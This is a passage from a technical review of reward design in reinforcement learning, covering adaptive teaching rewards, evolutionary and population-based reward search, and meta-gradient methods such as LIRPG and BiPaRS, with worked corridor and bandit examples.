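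The proof omits a condition it needs. Once the learner drops an action, the reward for that action no longer affects the score, so all values of that reward tie. The proof's rule breaks the tie by choosing the highest reward, which would bring the learner back to the action it just dropped. The argument works if the teacher keeps the penalty on dropped actions. Even then, the proof doesn't cover the full method, which adds the invariance and structural constraints.

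This result holds even if the target policy is not optimal, as long as choosing the actions with the highest advantage over it gives a near-optimal policy. In the corridor, even the values of a random walk would be enough. However, the guarantee that the designed reward preserves the task's solution assumes an optimal target policy.

### Experiments with one learner and with several

Devidze and colleagues tested ExpAdaRD with a tabular REINFORCE learner on variants of ExpRD's two test tasks, the grid of rooms and a line of cells with a key. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps, and the chance of a random move was 5% in the rooms and 10% on the line. The rooms also had an exit, in the corner opposite the goal, that ended the episode with no reward.

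They compared four rewards:

- the task reward
- an "invariance-only" reward, which satisfied the constraints but did not maximise any score
- a fixed reward with ExpRD's score
- the adaptive reward

In one setting, the learner started with a uniformly random policy. The other setting used five different starting policies, each weak in different places. In the rooms environment, learners with these policies took suboptimal actions with probability 0.5 at various gates between rooms. In the line environment, they did so with probability 0.7 in various states.

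In the rooms, learners reached good performance on the task reward significantly faster with ExpAdaRD than with any of the other three rewards, averaged over 40 runs. The advantage was larger with the five starting policies, as expected if a fixed reward cannot suit them all. ExpAdaRD also did best in both settings on the line, over 30 runs. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without episode counts or speed-up factors, so they are hard to compare with ExpRD's 25-fold gain in the earlier rooms experiment.

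The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting. Some of it may come from the size of the rewards, because ExpAdaRD quickly assigned large ones, and larger rewards make a policy-gradient learner take larger steps. A useful control would have been to design the reward once, using the new score for the starting policy, and keep it throughout training. The experiments did not test the kind of learner in the last row of the table either, because none of the starting policies was nearly certain of a wrong action.

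In these tests, each learner in the group had its own reward. Designing one reward for the whole group is harder. With a budget of one in the corridor, no reward can directly help both a learner that has trouble only in A and another that has trouble only in B. The teacher could add up the learners' scores and solve for the best compromise, which is no harder to compute. For learners that look different numbers of steps ahead, Devidze and colleagues suggest summing the score over several values of h.

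### What happens to invariance when the reward changes

Every reward that ExpAdaRD designs preserves the task's solution if the learner trains on it to the end, but a sequence of such rewards might not. Suppose the teacher starts with the best reward for the random learner, which gives 10 for moving right and −10 for moving left in both B and C, and later switches to the reward from the worked round, which only adds the penalty in A. Both rewards satisfy the constraints.

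Suppose the agent is in C under the later reward and knows that the teacher will restore the earlier one after the next step. Moving left gives a reward of 0, and from B the agent can then get 10 for moving right and 10 for leaving. The discounted return is 0.9 × (10 + 0.9 × 10) = 17.1, compared with 10 for leaving immediately.

ExpAdaRD avoids this case by changing the reward only between episodes. The learner stores states and actions without rewards in its buffer, so it can score old episodes with the current reward. But a learner that keeps value estimates would still carry over those based on earlier rewards. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive rewards could destabilise learning and leave the question open. A designer can recover the ordinary guarantee by fixing the reward late in training, provided the learner then converges.

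Changing the reward less often may also help. In the main experiments, the learner updated its policy every two episodes and the teacher redesigned the reward every five. Redesigning it every 100 or 1,000 episodes reduced the variation between runs without affecting overall performance. It also saves computation, because each redesign requires solving a constrained optimisation problem. Over 200,000 episodes, a teacher would solve 40,000 such problems if it redesigned the reward every five episodes, and 200 if it did so every 1,000.

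### Teaching without reading the learner's policy

ExpAdaRD requires the learner's action probabilities in every state and how often the learner visits each state. With human pupils, the teacher can only estimate these. Suppose a pupil moves right in state A 20% of the time, and the teacher has seen 25 attempts. The standard error is 8 percentage points, and the factor p²(1 − p)² is 3.6 times as large at an estimate of 28% as at 12%. The teacher has even less data on states the pupil seldom visits, and the pupil's behaviour may change while the teacher collects it.

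*Reward Training Wheels* (2025) describes a method for robots that requires less information. The designer supplies several auxiliary rewards, and a second reinforcement learning agent, the teacher, sets their weights. The teacher receives the history of the learner's performance and of the rewards, and its reward is the learner's return on the main task. It needs neither the learner's policy nor a solution to the task, but it has to learn how to teach by trial and error. Changing the weights does not by itself preserve the task's optimal policies. If a weight makes circling worthwhile for the learner, the teacher can detect the problem only from the drop in the learner's return.

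Judging a teacher by the learner's next update is also useful when the teacher supplies example behaviour instead of rewards. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's action probabilities on sequences the student produced. The teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a hint. It may take shortcuts that the student cannot follow without that information, or favour sequences that the student would rarely produce, so a more capable teacher can make the student worse. The paper therefore calls a teacher "reward-consistent" if matching it changes the student in the same direction as a policy-gradient step on the student's expected return. One such teacher starts from the student's current probabilities and shifts them towards better actions, so it stays close to what the student already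 does.

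## Searching for rewards with a population of agents

ExpRD and ExpAdaRD depend on a teacher who knows how good every action is. A designer without that knowledge can still test a reward by training a learner on it and comparing the learner's task return with the returns other rewards produce. The designer doesn't need a theory of why a reward helps, but the reward that scores best may suit only the kind of learner used in the tests.

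### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what such a search looks for. They fix a learner, a set of allowed rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the learner's whole history h in an environment. The optimal reward is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all allowed rewards r,

where the average covers both the choice of environment and the chance events while the learner trains on r. Fitness counts the whole lifetime, including the mistakes the learner makes early on. A reward that teaches a decent policy quickly can therefore beat one that teaches a perfect policy too late. Nothing requires r* to preserve the task's optimal policies. If the set includes the task reward, r* cannot have a lower expected fitness than the task reward, since the search could always choose the latter.

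The best reward depends on the learner, as the corridor shows. Suppose a learner adds up the discounted rewards of the next few steps and takes the action with the highest total. It breaks ties at random and replans after every step. Its fitness is the task return it collects from A.

| Designed reward | Looks one reward ahead | Looks two ahead | Looks three or more ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 5.83 | 7.36 | 8.1 |
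| Task reward and −1.71 for "left" in B | 7.36 | 7.36 | 8.1 |
| Task reward and shaping with V as the potential | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Task reward and a bonus of 2 for entering B | 6.81 | 8.1 | 0 |

With the task reward, a learner that considers only the next reward moves at random in A and B and leaves as soon as it reaches C. If v_A and v_B are its expected returns from A and B, then v_B = 0.9(5 + v_A / 2) and v_A = 0.9(v_A / 2 + v_B / 2), so v_B is 7.12 and v_A is 5.83. The penalty in B makes the learner go straight from B to the exit, which raises v_B to 9 and v_A to 7.36. The bonus makes it leave A at once, but it still moves at random in B, so its fitness is 6.81.

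The bonus works well for a learner that looks two rewards ahead but traps one that looks three ahead. In C, turning back earns 2 immediately, and the learner can then return to C and leave two steps later. The total is 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1, slightly more than the 10 for leaving now. The learner that looks two rewards ahead doesn't count the later 10, so it leaves. The one that looks three ahead turns back, faces the same choice each time it returns to C, and never leaves.

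A search that scored rewards only on the two-step learner would give the bonus and the potential the same score, 8.1, but the bonus would have zero fitness with a better planner. The designer can guard against this by averaging fitness over the learners that might use the reward. If one-step learners and full planners are equally likely, the task reward scores 6.96, the penalty 7.73 and the bonus 3.40. Halving the bonus to 1 raises its score to 7.45, because it still gets the one-step learner to leave A but is now below the limit of 1.9.

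### What exhaustive searches found

In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and an agent that had drunk became thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, using Q-learning agents with lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

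The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a thirst penalty of 0.04, even though the fitness function does not depend on thirst. Every reward that beat the best one that did not depend on thirst penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. If the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but did not eat often enough. Because drinking matters in every environment, the search could find a reward that encouraged it, but the location of the water changed between environments, so each agent had to learn that for itself.

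The simplest translation of fitness into reward, a positive number for eating and zero otherwise, did very badly. A small negative reward for every hungry step did much better. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's initial value estimates were close to zero. Negative rewards lower the estimates for actions the agent has tried, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A constant offset matters in potential-based shaping because it interacts with initial estimates in the same way.

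Another experiment in the same grid used two boxes that contained food when closed. To eat, the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half-open than in any other state (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents with this reward function practised reaching and opening boxes during the foodless period, and they ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn about boxes after the food appeared.

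### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a learner can do better by pursuing a reward that differs from its designer's goal. Real learners are limited in how far they plan, what they can observe or how they represent the world, and a different reward can compensate for these limits. They conjecture that a learner without such limits would gain nothing from a different reward.

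In their clearest test, Sorg and colleagues varied the planning depth, d. A simulated bird lived in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see the worm, which could be up to eight steps away, but planned only d steps ahead. For each d from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weighted sum of two rewards, one for eating and one for taking actions the bird had not taken recently. The second reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place, so it was 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten.

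At planning depth 0, the bird moved at random regardless of its reward, and at depth 8 or more it behaved optimally with only the reward for eating. At depths in between, the recency term helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. In the corridor, shaping also stops helping once the learner looks far enough ahead. Shaping with V adds 2.27 to the fitness of a learner that looks one reward ahead, 0.74 for one that looks two ahead, and nothing for one that looks three ahead.

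The effect was much larger when the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only from the worm's own location. Its model of the world treated each observation as complete, so after finding a worm somewhere it expected to find worms there again. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, over 200 sampled environments:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
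| Eating only | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found: 0.147 for eating, 0.989 for the recency term | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than one that wandered aimlessly. The bird with the best reward systematically checked one corridor after another. In longer runs, Sorg and colleagues found that it ate about 65% as often as a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked. The reward made up for much of the missing memory, though a designer able to add the memory would do better to add it.

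Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping could not have achieved this, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged and the optimal policy in the bird's faulty model was the problem. Their argument holds for a learner that plans to the end, but not for one that plans only d steps ahead. For that learner, the shaping rewards add up to γ^dΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), and the term for the last state s_d serves as an estimate of the rewards beyond the planning horizon. With the potential, even the learner with the shortest horizon in the corridor therefore reaches a fitness of 8.1. So potentials can compensate for short planning, but not for a wrong model or a missing observation.

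Rewards found by search can carry over to other environments if their features are general enough. In two more grid worlds, the learner's model was wrong about one spot, either a dark room whose two cells the learner couldn't tell apart or a fan that blew it away from the worm. Sorg and colleagues added a term to the reward for how badly the model had recently predicted each transition. The best rewards penalised this error heavily, so the learner took a longer route that avoided the spot.

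| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best possible | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 barely reduced performance, whereas only a narrow range of thirst penalties was useful. Two similar worlds provide weak evidence for transfer, as the paper acknowledges, but any designer can easily check a reward found by search by rounding its weights.

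Their last test used Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 per step. The best reward they found was about h − 0.1, where h is the tip's height, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the line is at 0.5. With this reward, a Q-learner finished 50 episodes in fewer steps than with the usual one at all but the coarsest resolution of its value estimates. Changing the reward often helped more than improving the resolution. But an agent that could hold its tip just below the line would earn about 0.4 per step indefinitely and never finish. Presumably the reward worked because this learner could not do that, so this is another reward that a more capable learner might exploit.

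### Evolving parameters and programs

An exhaustive search tests poor candidate rewards as thoroughly as promising ones. An evolutionary search starts with a few candidates, scores each by its fitness, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the survivors. This search needs no gradient, so the reward can be any function a computer can evaluate.

Ackley and Littman evolved a learner's reward in this way as early as 1991. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) explains that each of their agents inherited two neural networks. One chose the agent's actions and kept learning throughout its life. The other rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed until the agent died, so only evolution could change the agent's reward.

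Elfwing and colleagues evolved agents that had to capture food, searching over the weights of a potential and settings such as the learning rate. This combines search with the policy invariance of potential-based shaping, so it cannot find rewards like the bird's recency term, which helped by changing what the learner pursued.

The candidates can also be small programs that compute a reward, as in Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. A program in the corridor might read "if the next cell is B, return 2, otherwise return 0". A mutation could change the 2 to a 1, which is enough to make the reward safe for a full planner, and a crossover could insert a condition from another program. The designer specifies only the building blocks instead of listing every possible reward in advance. Most random edits are useless, which is the main reason later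 systems such as Eureka have a language model propose the changes.

A more modest approach keeps the reward's form and evolves only its parameters. According to Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Faust and colleagues did this in 2019 for simulated continuous control. They added an evolutionary layer to ordinary reinforcement learning to tune parameterised versions of each environment's standard reward, and ranked the candidates by the true task objective.

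Muszyński and colleagues searched a very small space of reward functions in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the agent's own paddle) and gave the agent a reward of either 0 or 1 while the ball was in each, which makes eight possible reward functions. They started with three of these and trained a deep Q-learning agent on each. After every million steps, they dropped the worst for each of three goals and added two new ones.

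When the goal in Pong was to win, the surviving reward function rewarded the agent only when the ball was behind the opponent. When the goal was long rallies, it rewarded the agent when the ball was anywhere except behind the agent's own paddle. Both are sensible. When the goal was to lose, the surviving function gave no reward. The more obvious choice, rewarding the agent for letting the ball past, also scored very well. An agent that learns nothing loses at Pong anyway, so several reward functions reached nearly the same score, and the algorithm broke ties at random. When a reward function's fitness is close to the maximum, its survival is weak evidence that it helps the agent learn.

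### Population-based training

All these searches train a learner for each candidate and keep only the score. Population-based training also keeps the learner, and changes the rewards during training. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used it in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* to train agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. After five minutes, the team with more captures wins.

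Each player takes thousands of actions before learning whether its team has won, and agents that trained on the result alone learned nothing. The game also awards points for events along the way, and these points take thirteen different values. Each agent had a table with its own reward for each of the thirteen. The events included picking up the opposing flag, capturing it, tagging an opponent and conceding a capture. The inner loop trained the agent to maximise these rewards, and the outer loop adjusted the table to make its team win more often. Training went as follows:

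1. Thirty agents trained in parallel, playing two against two with teammates and opponents of similar skill from the same population. Every game took place on a new, randomly generated map.
2. From time to time, the system compared an agent with another one chosen at random. It used Elo ratings, the chess system that predicts results from past games, to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second.
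3. If the estimate fell below a threshold, which the paper gives as 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's neural network, reward table and settings such as the learning rate.
4. The system then raised or lowered copied values by 20%, with a probability of 5%.
5. The agent played 1,000 games before it could change again, so that the new values had time to affect its play.

The changes in step 4 are small. If each value changes independently, about half of all copies keep the reward table unchanged, and doubling a reward takes four increases. Multiplying by 0.8 or 1.2 can't turn a reward into a penalty or change a value that starts at zero, so the starting table determines which events the agents will ever seek or avoid.

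The agents' rewards changed as they became more skilled during training. Early on, the rewards put a large weight on picking up the flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base. ExpAdaRD also moves the reward to wherever the learner is currently weak, but it calculates the change from a known solution, whereas this method used only which agents won.

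Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents in tournaments with 40 people with experience of such games, on maps that neither side had seen. Two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two humans. A human paired with an agent beat a team of two agents about 5% of the time. After twelve hours of practice against a fixed pair of agents, two professional games testers won only 25% of games on changing maps. On a single map, however, they learned the agents' usual routes within six hours and could then beat them consistently.

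The agents' advantage came partly from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than the humans did.

It is less clear how much of this came from the evolved rewards. An agent that trained against itself on Quake's default points levelled off below strong human players, while the full agent performed well above them. But the full agent also had a population to play against, evolved learning settings and a network that worked on two timescales. Comparing two intermediate versions isolates the effect of the reward better. Both trained in a population without the two-timescale network, one with the default points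 and the other with evolved rewards. The paper reports that the combination of all the components performed best, which is stronger evidence for the combination than for the evolved rewards alone.

When the search copies an agent's network together with its reward, a reward may spread because of skills the agent learned under an earlier one. The final table gives little weight to picking up the flag, but it has only trained agents that already knew how to do that, so it might be a poor reward for a beginner. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) calls methods that pass on learned skills Lamarckian and methods that restart every learner Darwinian, and it describes restarting as inefficient because it discards knowledge. That objection is fair if the designer wants one good agent, but a designer who wants to reuse the reward with other agents has to restart, because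 only training from scratch shows what an agent can learn from that reward alone.

### When other agents are learning too

The definition of an optimal reward assumes that the environments come from a fixed distribution. Abrantes and colleagues point out that if the other players are also learning, each player's fitness depends on what the others currently do, so the best reward keeps changing. The evolution of rewards may then have no fixed point.

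In a social dilemma, where each agent gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate, the outcome also depends on which agents the outer loop compares. Suppose each of two agents can give up 3 points so that the other gains 5. If both give, each gains 2, and if neither gives, both get 0. Suppose also that each agent's designed reward is its own gain plus w times its partner's. Giving then changes an agent's designed reward by 5w − 3, so it gives if w is above 0.6.

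When an agent with w = 1 is paired with one with w = 0, the generous agent gets −3 and the selfish one gets 5. An outer loop that ranks individuals copies the selfish agent, and after enough rounds nobody gives. If the outer loop instead ranks pairs by their total gain, two generous agents score 4, a mixed pair 2 and two selfish agents 0, so generosity spreads. The game and the learners are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of fitness measure determines the outcome.

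The comparison step in capture the flag is closer to ranking groups, since it predicts how a team of two copies of an agent would do. But the prediction is based on individual ratings and assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, so an agent that plays well only alongside copies of itself would not get full credit.

Abrantes and colleagues avoid the outer loop. In their simulations, agents carry genes and can reproduce, and each agent's reward reflects the survival and spread of its genes, including the copies carried by relatives. The more closely two agents are related, the more they cooperate. In two simple environments, these agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This works only in a simulation, where the designer can tell the learning algorithm who is related to whom. Relatives also cooperate only when the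 benefit to their shared genes outweighs what the helper gives up. In the example above, siblings who share half their genes would have w = 0.5, which is too low for either to give.

### Cost, noise and short-sighted selection

The search with the boxes tried 54,000 rewards, each in 200 environments of 10,000 steps, or 108 billion simulated steps for every combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Such grids grow exponentially with the number of weights. Five values for each of thirteen event rewards would give 1.2 billion candidates. Population-based training needed only thirty agents, but each played 450,000 games, more than four years of game time, and the system ran 1,920 game processes in parallel. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) reduces the computation in a different way, by using the learner's own experience to estimate the direction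 in which to change the reward.

Noise increases the computation needed to compare rewards. In the corridor, a learner that looks one reward ahead scores 5.83 on average with the task reward and 6.81 with the bonus of 2. The standard deviation of its return between episodes is 2.0 with the task reward and 1.6 with the bonus. The designer needs about 28 episodes with each reward before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Training a real learner also adds variation between runs, which more test episodes cannot remove.

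Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. Suppose thirty candidate rewards are all as good as the task reward, and the designer scores each over ten episodes. The highest score will average about 7, which is above the bonus's true score of 6.81. The designer can correct for this by scoring the few best candidates again on fresh runs and using only the new scores to compare them with the task reward.

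Short-sighted selection is harder to fix because more data does not help. Jaderberg and colleagues list greediness and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the limitations of population-based training. Suppose agents in the corridor look one reward ahead at the start of training, then two, then three, which is roughly what happens as value estimates spread back from the exit. Agents with the bonus of 2 lead by 6.81 to 5.83 at the first comparison and by 8.1 to 7.36 at the second. If the whole population has copied them before the third stage, no agent still has the plain task reward, and every agent's fitness drops to zero.

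This population can still recover by chance, since a 20% reduction takes the bonus from 2 to 1.6, below the limit of 1.9. A bonus of 5 would have won the same two comparisons, but it would need five such reductions to fall below the limit. The first four would not improve fitness, so selection would not favour them.

Bai and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which the population loses "late bloomers" that start slowly but would have ended up ahead. A variant called FIRE PBT tries to protect them by splitting the population into subpopulations and considering each agent's rate of improvement. It assumes that when two networks have similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. This would not have helped in the corridor, because the bonus agents gain 1.29 between the first two comparisons and the others gain 1.53, a difference too small to signal the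 coming collapse. Keeping a few agents on the unmodified task reward, and never letting them copy others, would at least preserve agents to return to.

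## Learning rewards by gradient through the learner's updates

A population search uses only the learner's scores. But if the learner is a program, the designer also knows the formula it uses to update its policy, and the reward appears in that formula. With calculus, the designer can work out how a small change in the reward affects the learner's next policy, and how that policy affects the task return. The resulting gradient can be used to improve the reward within a single training run.

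The problem has two levels. On the inner level, the learner adjusts its policy parameters, θ, to increase its return under the designed reward. On the outer level, the designer adjusts the reward's parameters, η, to increase the task return of the resulting policy. Here η stands for all the adjustable numbers in the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. The designer still seeks an optimal reward as Singh and colleagues define it, but uses gradient steps instead of their exhaustive search.

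### The chain rule from reward to task return

Sorg, Lewis and Singh introduced the idea in 2010 with policy gradient for reward design (PGRD). PGRD works for planning agents, which choose actions by looking ahead in a model, and it changes only the reward, not the planner. For example, suppose a planner chooses between two slot-machine arms with task rewards of 1 and 0, and the designer adds an intrinsic reward η to arm 1. If the planner picks arm 1 with probability σ(1 + η), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then at η = 0 it picks arm 1 73% of the time, and the task return rises at a rate of 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 per unit of η.

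A learning agent is harder to handle, because the reward affects its behaviour only through its updates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, solved this for policy-gradient learners with a method called LIRPG. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step with step size α,

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_D(θ, η),

where J_D is the expected return from the task reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward. If J is the expected task return alone, the chain rule gives

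∇_η J(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J(θ′) · ∇_η θ′.

The first factor is the usual policy gradient for the task reward. In the second factor, the old θ and the task reward both drop out, because neither depends on η. For one action aₜ in state sₜ, this leaves

∇_η θ′ ≈ αλ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) · Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where r_η is the intrinsic reward and the sum runs over all steps i from t onwards. Raising the intrinsic reward at some step makes the learner more likely to repeat the actions that led there. The outer gradient favours this if repeating those actions also increases the task return.

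One round of LIRPG goes as follows:

1. The learner plays an episode with policy θ.
2. It updates its policy to θ′, using the sum of both rewards.
3. The designer estimates the task gradient at θ′ from the same episode, reweighting the data by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take each action.
4. The designer multiplies the two factors and takes a step in η.

The reweighting in step 3 makes a second episode unnecessary. ExpAdaRD uses the same chain rule, but its teacher already has the value of every action, whereas LIRPG estimates these values from the task returns the learner collects.

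### One update with two arms

Suppose a learner faces the same two arms and picks arm 1 with probability p = σ(θ), starting from θ = 0, so p = 0.5. With λ = 1, its expected designed return is p(1 + η), and the gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + η). With a step size of 1 and η = 0, one update gives θ′ = 0.25.

The new probability of arm 1 is σ(0.25) = 0.562, and the task gradient there is 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246. Raising η by one unit would have raised θ′ by 0.25. The outer gradient is therefore 0.246 × 0.25 = 0.06, which is positive, so the designer increases the reward for arm 1.

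It will keep doing so, because both factors are positive for all values of θ and η. But the learner's update is θ + αp(1 − p)(1 + η), so setting η to 1 has the same effect as doubling the step size. The learned reward adds no information about the arms in this example. In longer tasks it can do more, for example by strengthening the update in some states and weakening it in others, or by rewarding an action immediately when its result comes much later.

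### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm with a learned value function, and trained the combination on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. It beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and on nine the improvement was more than 10% on a scale normalised by human scores. On 13 games, it also beat a version of A2C that received a small constant bonus for staying alive.

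These figures overstate the gain somewhat. For each game, the plotted result is the best from a search over six values of λ and four values of another setting, while the baseline kept its default settings. Picking the best of 24 noisy averages would alone raise the result by about two standard errors. Because the baseline's step size was not tuned, the comparison also does not rule out the effect in the bandit. The learned rewards for most actions did vary within an episode, so they were more than a constant preference for certain actions.

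The tests on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed robots learn to move, are fairer because Zheng and colleagues did not tune for individual tasks. To make the reward sparse, they gave the agent the accumulated sum only every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, LIRPG significantly improved on PPO in four of the five tasks but did worse on the four-legged Ant.

They also trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone. This worked about as well as the mixture in three tasks, better on HalfCheetah, and worse on Hopper. The learned reward had therefore encoded much of the task, since a bonus for staying alive could not have trained a robot to move forward.

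### What one update leaves out

LIRPG evaluates a reward by the policy after a single update, so, like ExpAdaRD, it does little to correct a learner that almost always makes a wrong choice. In the bandit, when the learner picks arm 1 only 1% of the time, the outer gradient is about 0.0001, which is about 600 times smaller than when it picks arm 1 half the time.

This can also lead the outer loop to a harmful reward. One example uses the earlier bonus for entering cell B of the corridor, which becomes a trap above 1.9. The learner starts in A, and the figures are calculated from its exact expected returns with a small step. If the learner moves at random in every cell, the outer gradient is −0.84 per unit of step size, so LIRPG turns the bonus into a penalty. This is correct because the bonus would mostly hold the learner back in B and C.

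Suppose the learner moves right 20% of the time in A but 99% of the time in B and C. The outer gradient is +0.34. The bonus helps in A, and the harm in B and C contributes less than 0.0002 because one update barely changes the learner's behavior there. As long as the learner does not yet reliably move right in A, the outer loop keeps raising the bonus, even past 1.9. At a bonus of 3, every update makes the learner slightly more likely to turn back from C, but the outer gradient reflects this only after this tendency has begun to develop.

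*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the calculation further. Its method, MBRD, computes the policy gradients for the task reward and the intrinsic reward at the learner's current policy, and changes the intrinsic reward to make the two gradients point the same way. In the bandit, if we leave out a term that limits the size of the gradient, MBRD gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, close to LIRPG's 0.0615.

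The proof that MBRD solves the outer problem assumes the update leaves the task gradient unchanged, which holds only for small steps. With a step size of 20, the bandit learner would move to θ = 5, where the task gradient is 0.007 instead of 0.25. MBRD also uses only the current policy, so it has the same limitation in the corridor.

MBRD learned faster than LIRPG and reached higher returns in three small grid worlds and two MuJoCo tasks. In one grid world, a version of the hungry-thirsty problem, MBRD learned to reward drinking about as much as eating, although only eating earned task reward. Wang and colleagues built MBRD's reward from a list of relevant events, such as eating and drinking, so some of its advantage may come from that prior knowledge.

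### Learning how far to trust a supplied reward

Designers often have a shaping reward already and do not know whether it is any good. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep the supplied reward f and learn a weight for it in each state and action. The designed reward is

R(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

and the outer loop adjusts the weight function z to increase the task return. A weight of 0 ignores the supplied reward, and a negative weight reverses it. The method, BiPaRS, needs the derivative of the policy with respect to the weights, and Hu and colleagues approximate it in three ways:

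- *Explicit mapping* gives the weights to the policy as an extra input and differentiates through that input. This is the cheapest, but it measures how the policy reacts to seeing a different weight, which may not match the effect of training with that weight.
- *Meta-gradient learning* differentiates through the latest update, as LIRPG does.
- *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also carries forward the effect of earlier updates. This requires second derivatives of the policy, which are very expensive for large networks unless the designer approximates or drops them.

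The bandit example shows how the last two methods differ. After a second update with the same η, θ is 0.496. Meta-gradient learning counts only the second update, so it calculates the effect of η on θ as 0.246. The incremental version also includes most of the 0.25 from the first update, for a total of 0.488.

Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. The only task reward was −1 when the pole fell. The shaping reward f was 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the pole's tilt. With two possible actions, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps, while every shaping method came close to 200, including simply adding f to the task reward. With continuous actions, BiPaRS gave this useful shaping reward more weight, raising the average weight from 1 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with the incremental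 version.

Hu and colleagues then reversed the shaping reward to penalise the agent by 0.1 for reducing the tilt. When they simply added this penalty to the reward, performance stayed poor throughout. With continuous actions, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps, and the other two versions came close to PPO's unshaped level of about 180. Their weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. When Hu and colleagues trained new policies with these weights, the agents learned faster than PPO alone and ended up performing better.

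A consistently wrong reward is easy to repair in this way, because changing its sign makes it right. Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 are a harder test. With two actions, all three versions of BiPaRS reached about 150 steps, which beat the other shaping methods but was below the 170 that PPO reached with no shaping reward.

The extra flexibility of separate weights can also hurt performance. When the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight for all states did better than any version of BiPaRS. Separate weights did better only when Hu and colleagues made the reward helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left. A single weight is therefore the better starting point for a designer who expects the errors to be uniform.

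In five MuJoCo tasks, the shaping reward encouraged low torque in the robot's joints. On Hopper, the two meta-gradient versions earned far more task reward than the alternatives. They first reduced the torque, then raised it again as the weights changed. The torque reward came from earlier work, where it was a safety constraint, but Hu and colleagues state that they cared only about the task return. Any two-level method will learn to discard a supplied reward that interferes with the task reward, so if low torque matters for its own sake, it has to be part of the task reward.

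### Differentiating the end of training

Instead of one update, a designer can ask how the reward affects the policy the learner finally settles on. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, do this with a method called BARFI. They assume that the learner converges to some θ* where its update direction, Δ(θ, η), is zero. If η changes slightly, θ* has to move so that Δ stays zero:

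A + H · dθ*/dη = 0, so dθ*/dη = −H⁻¹A.

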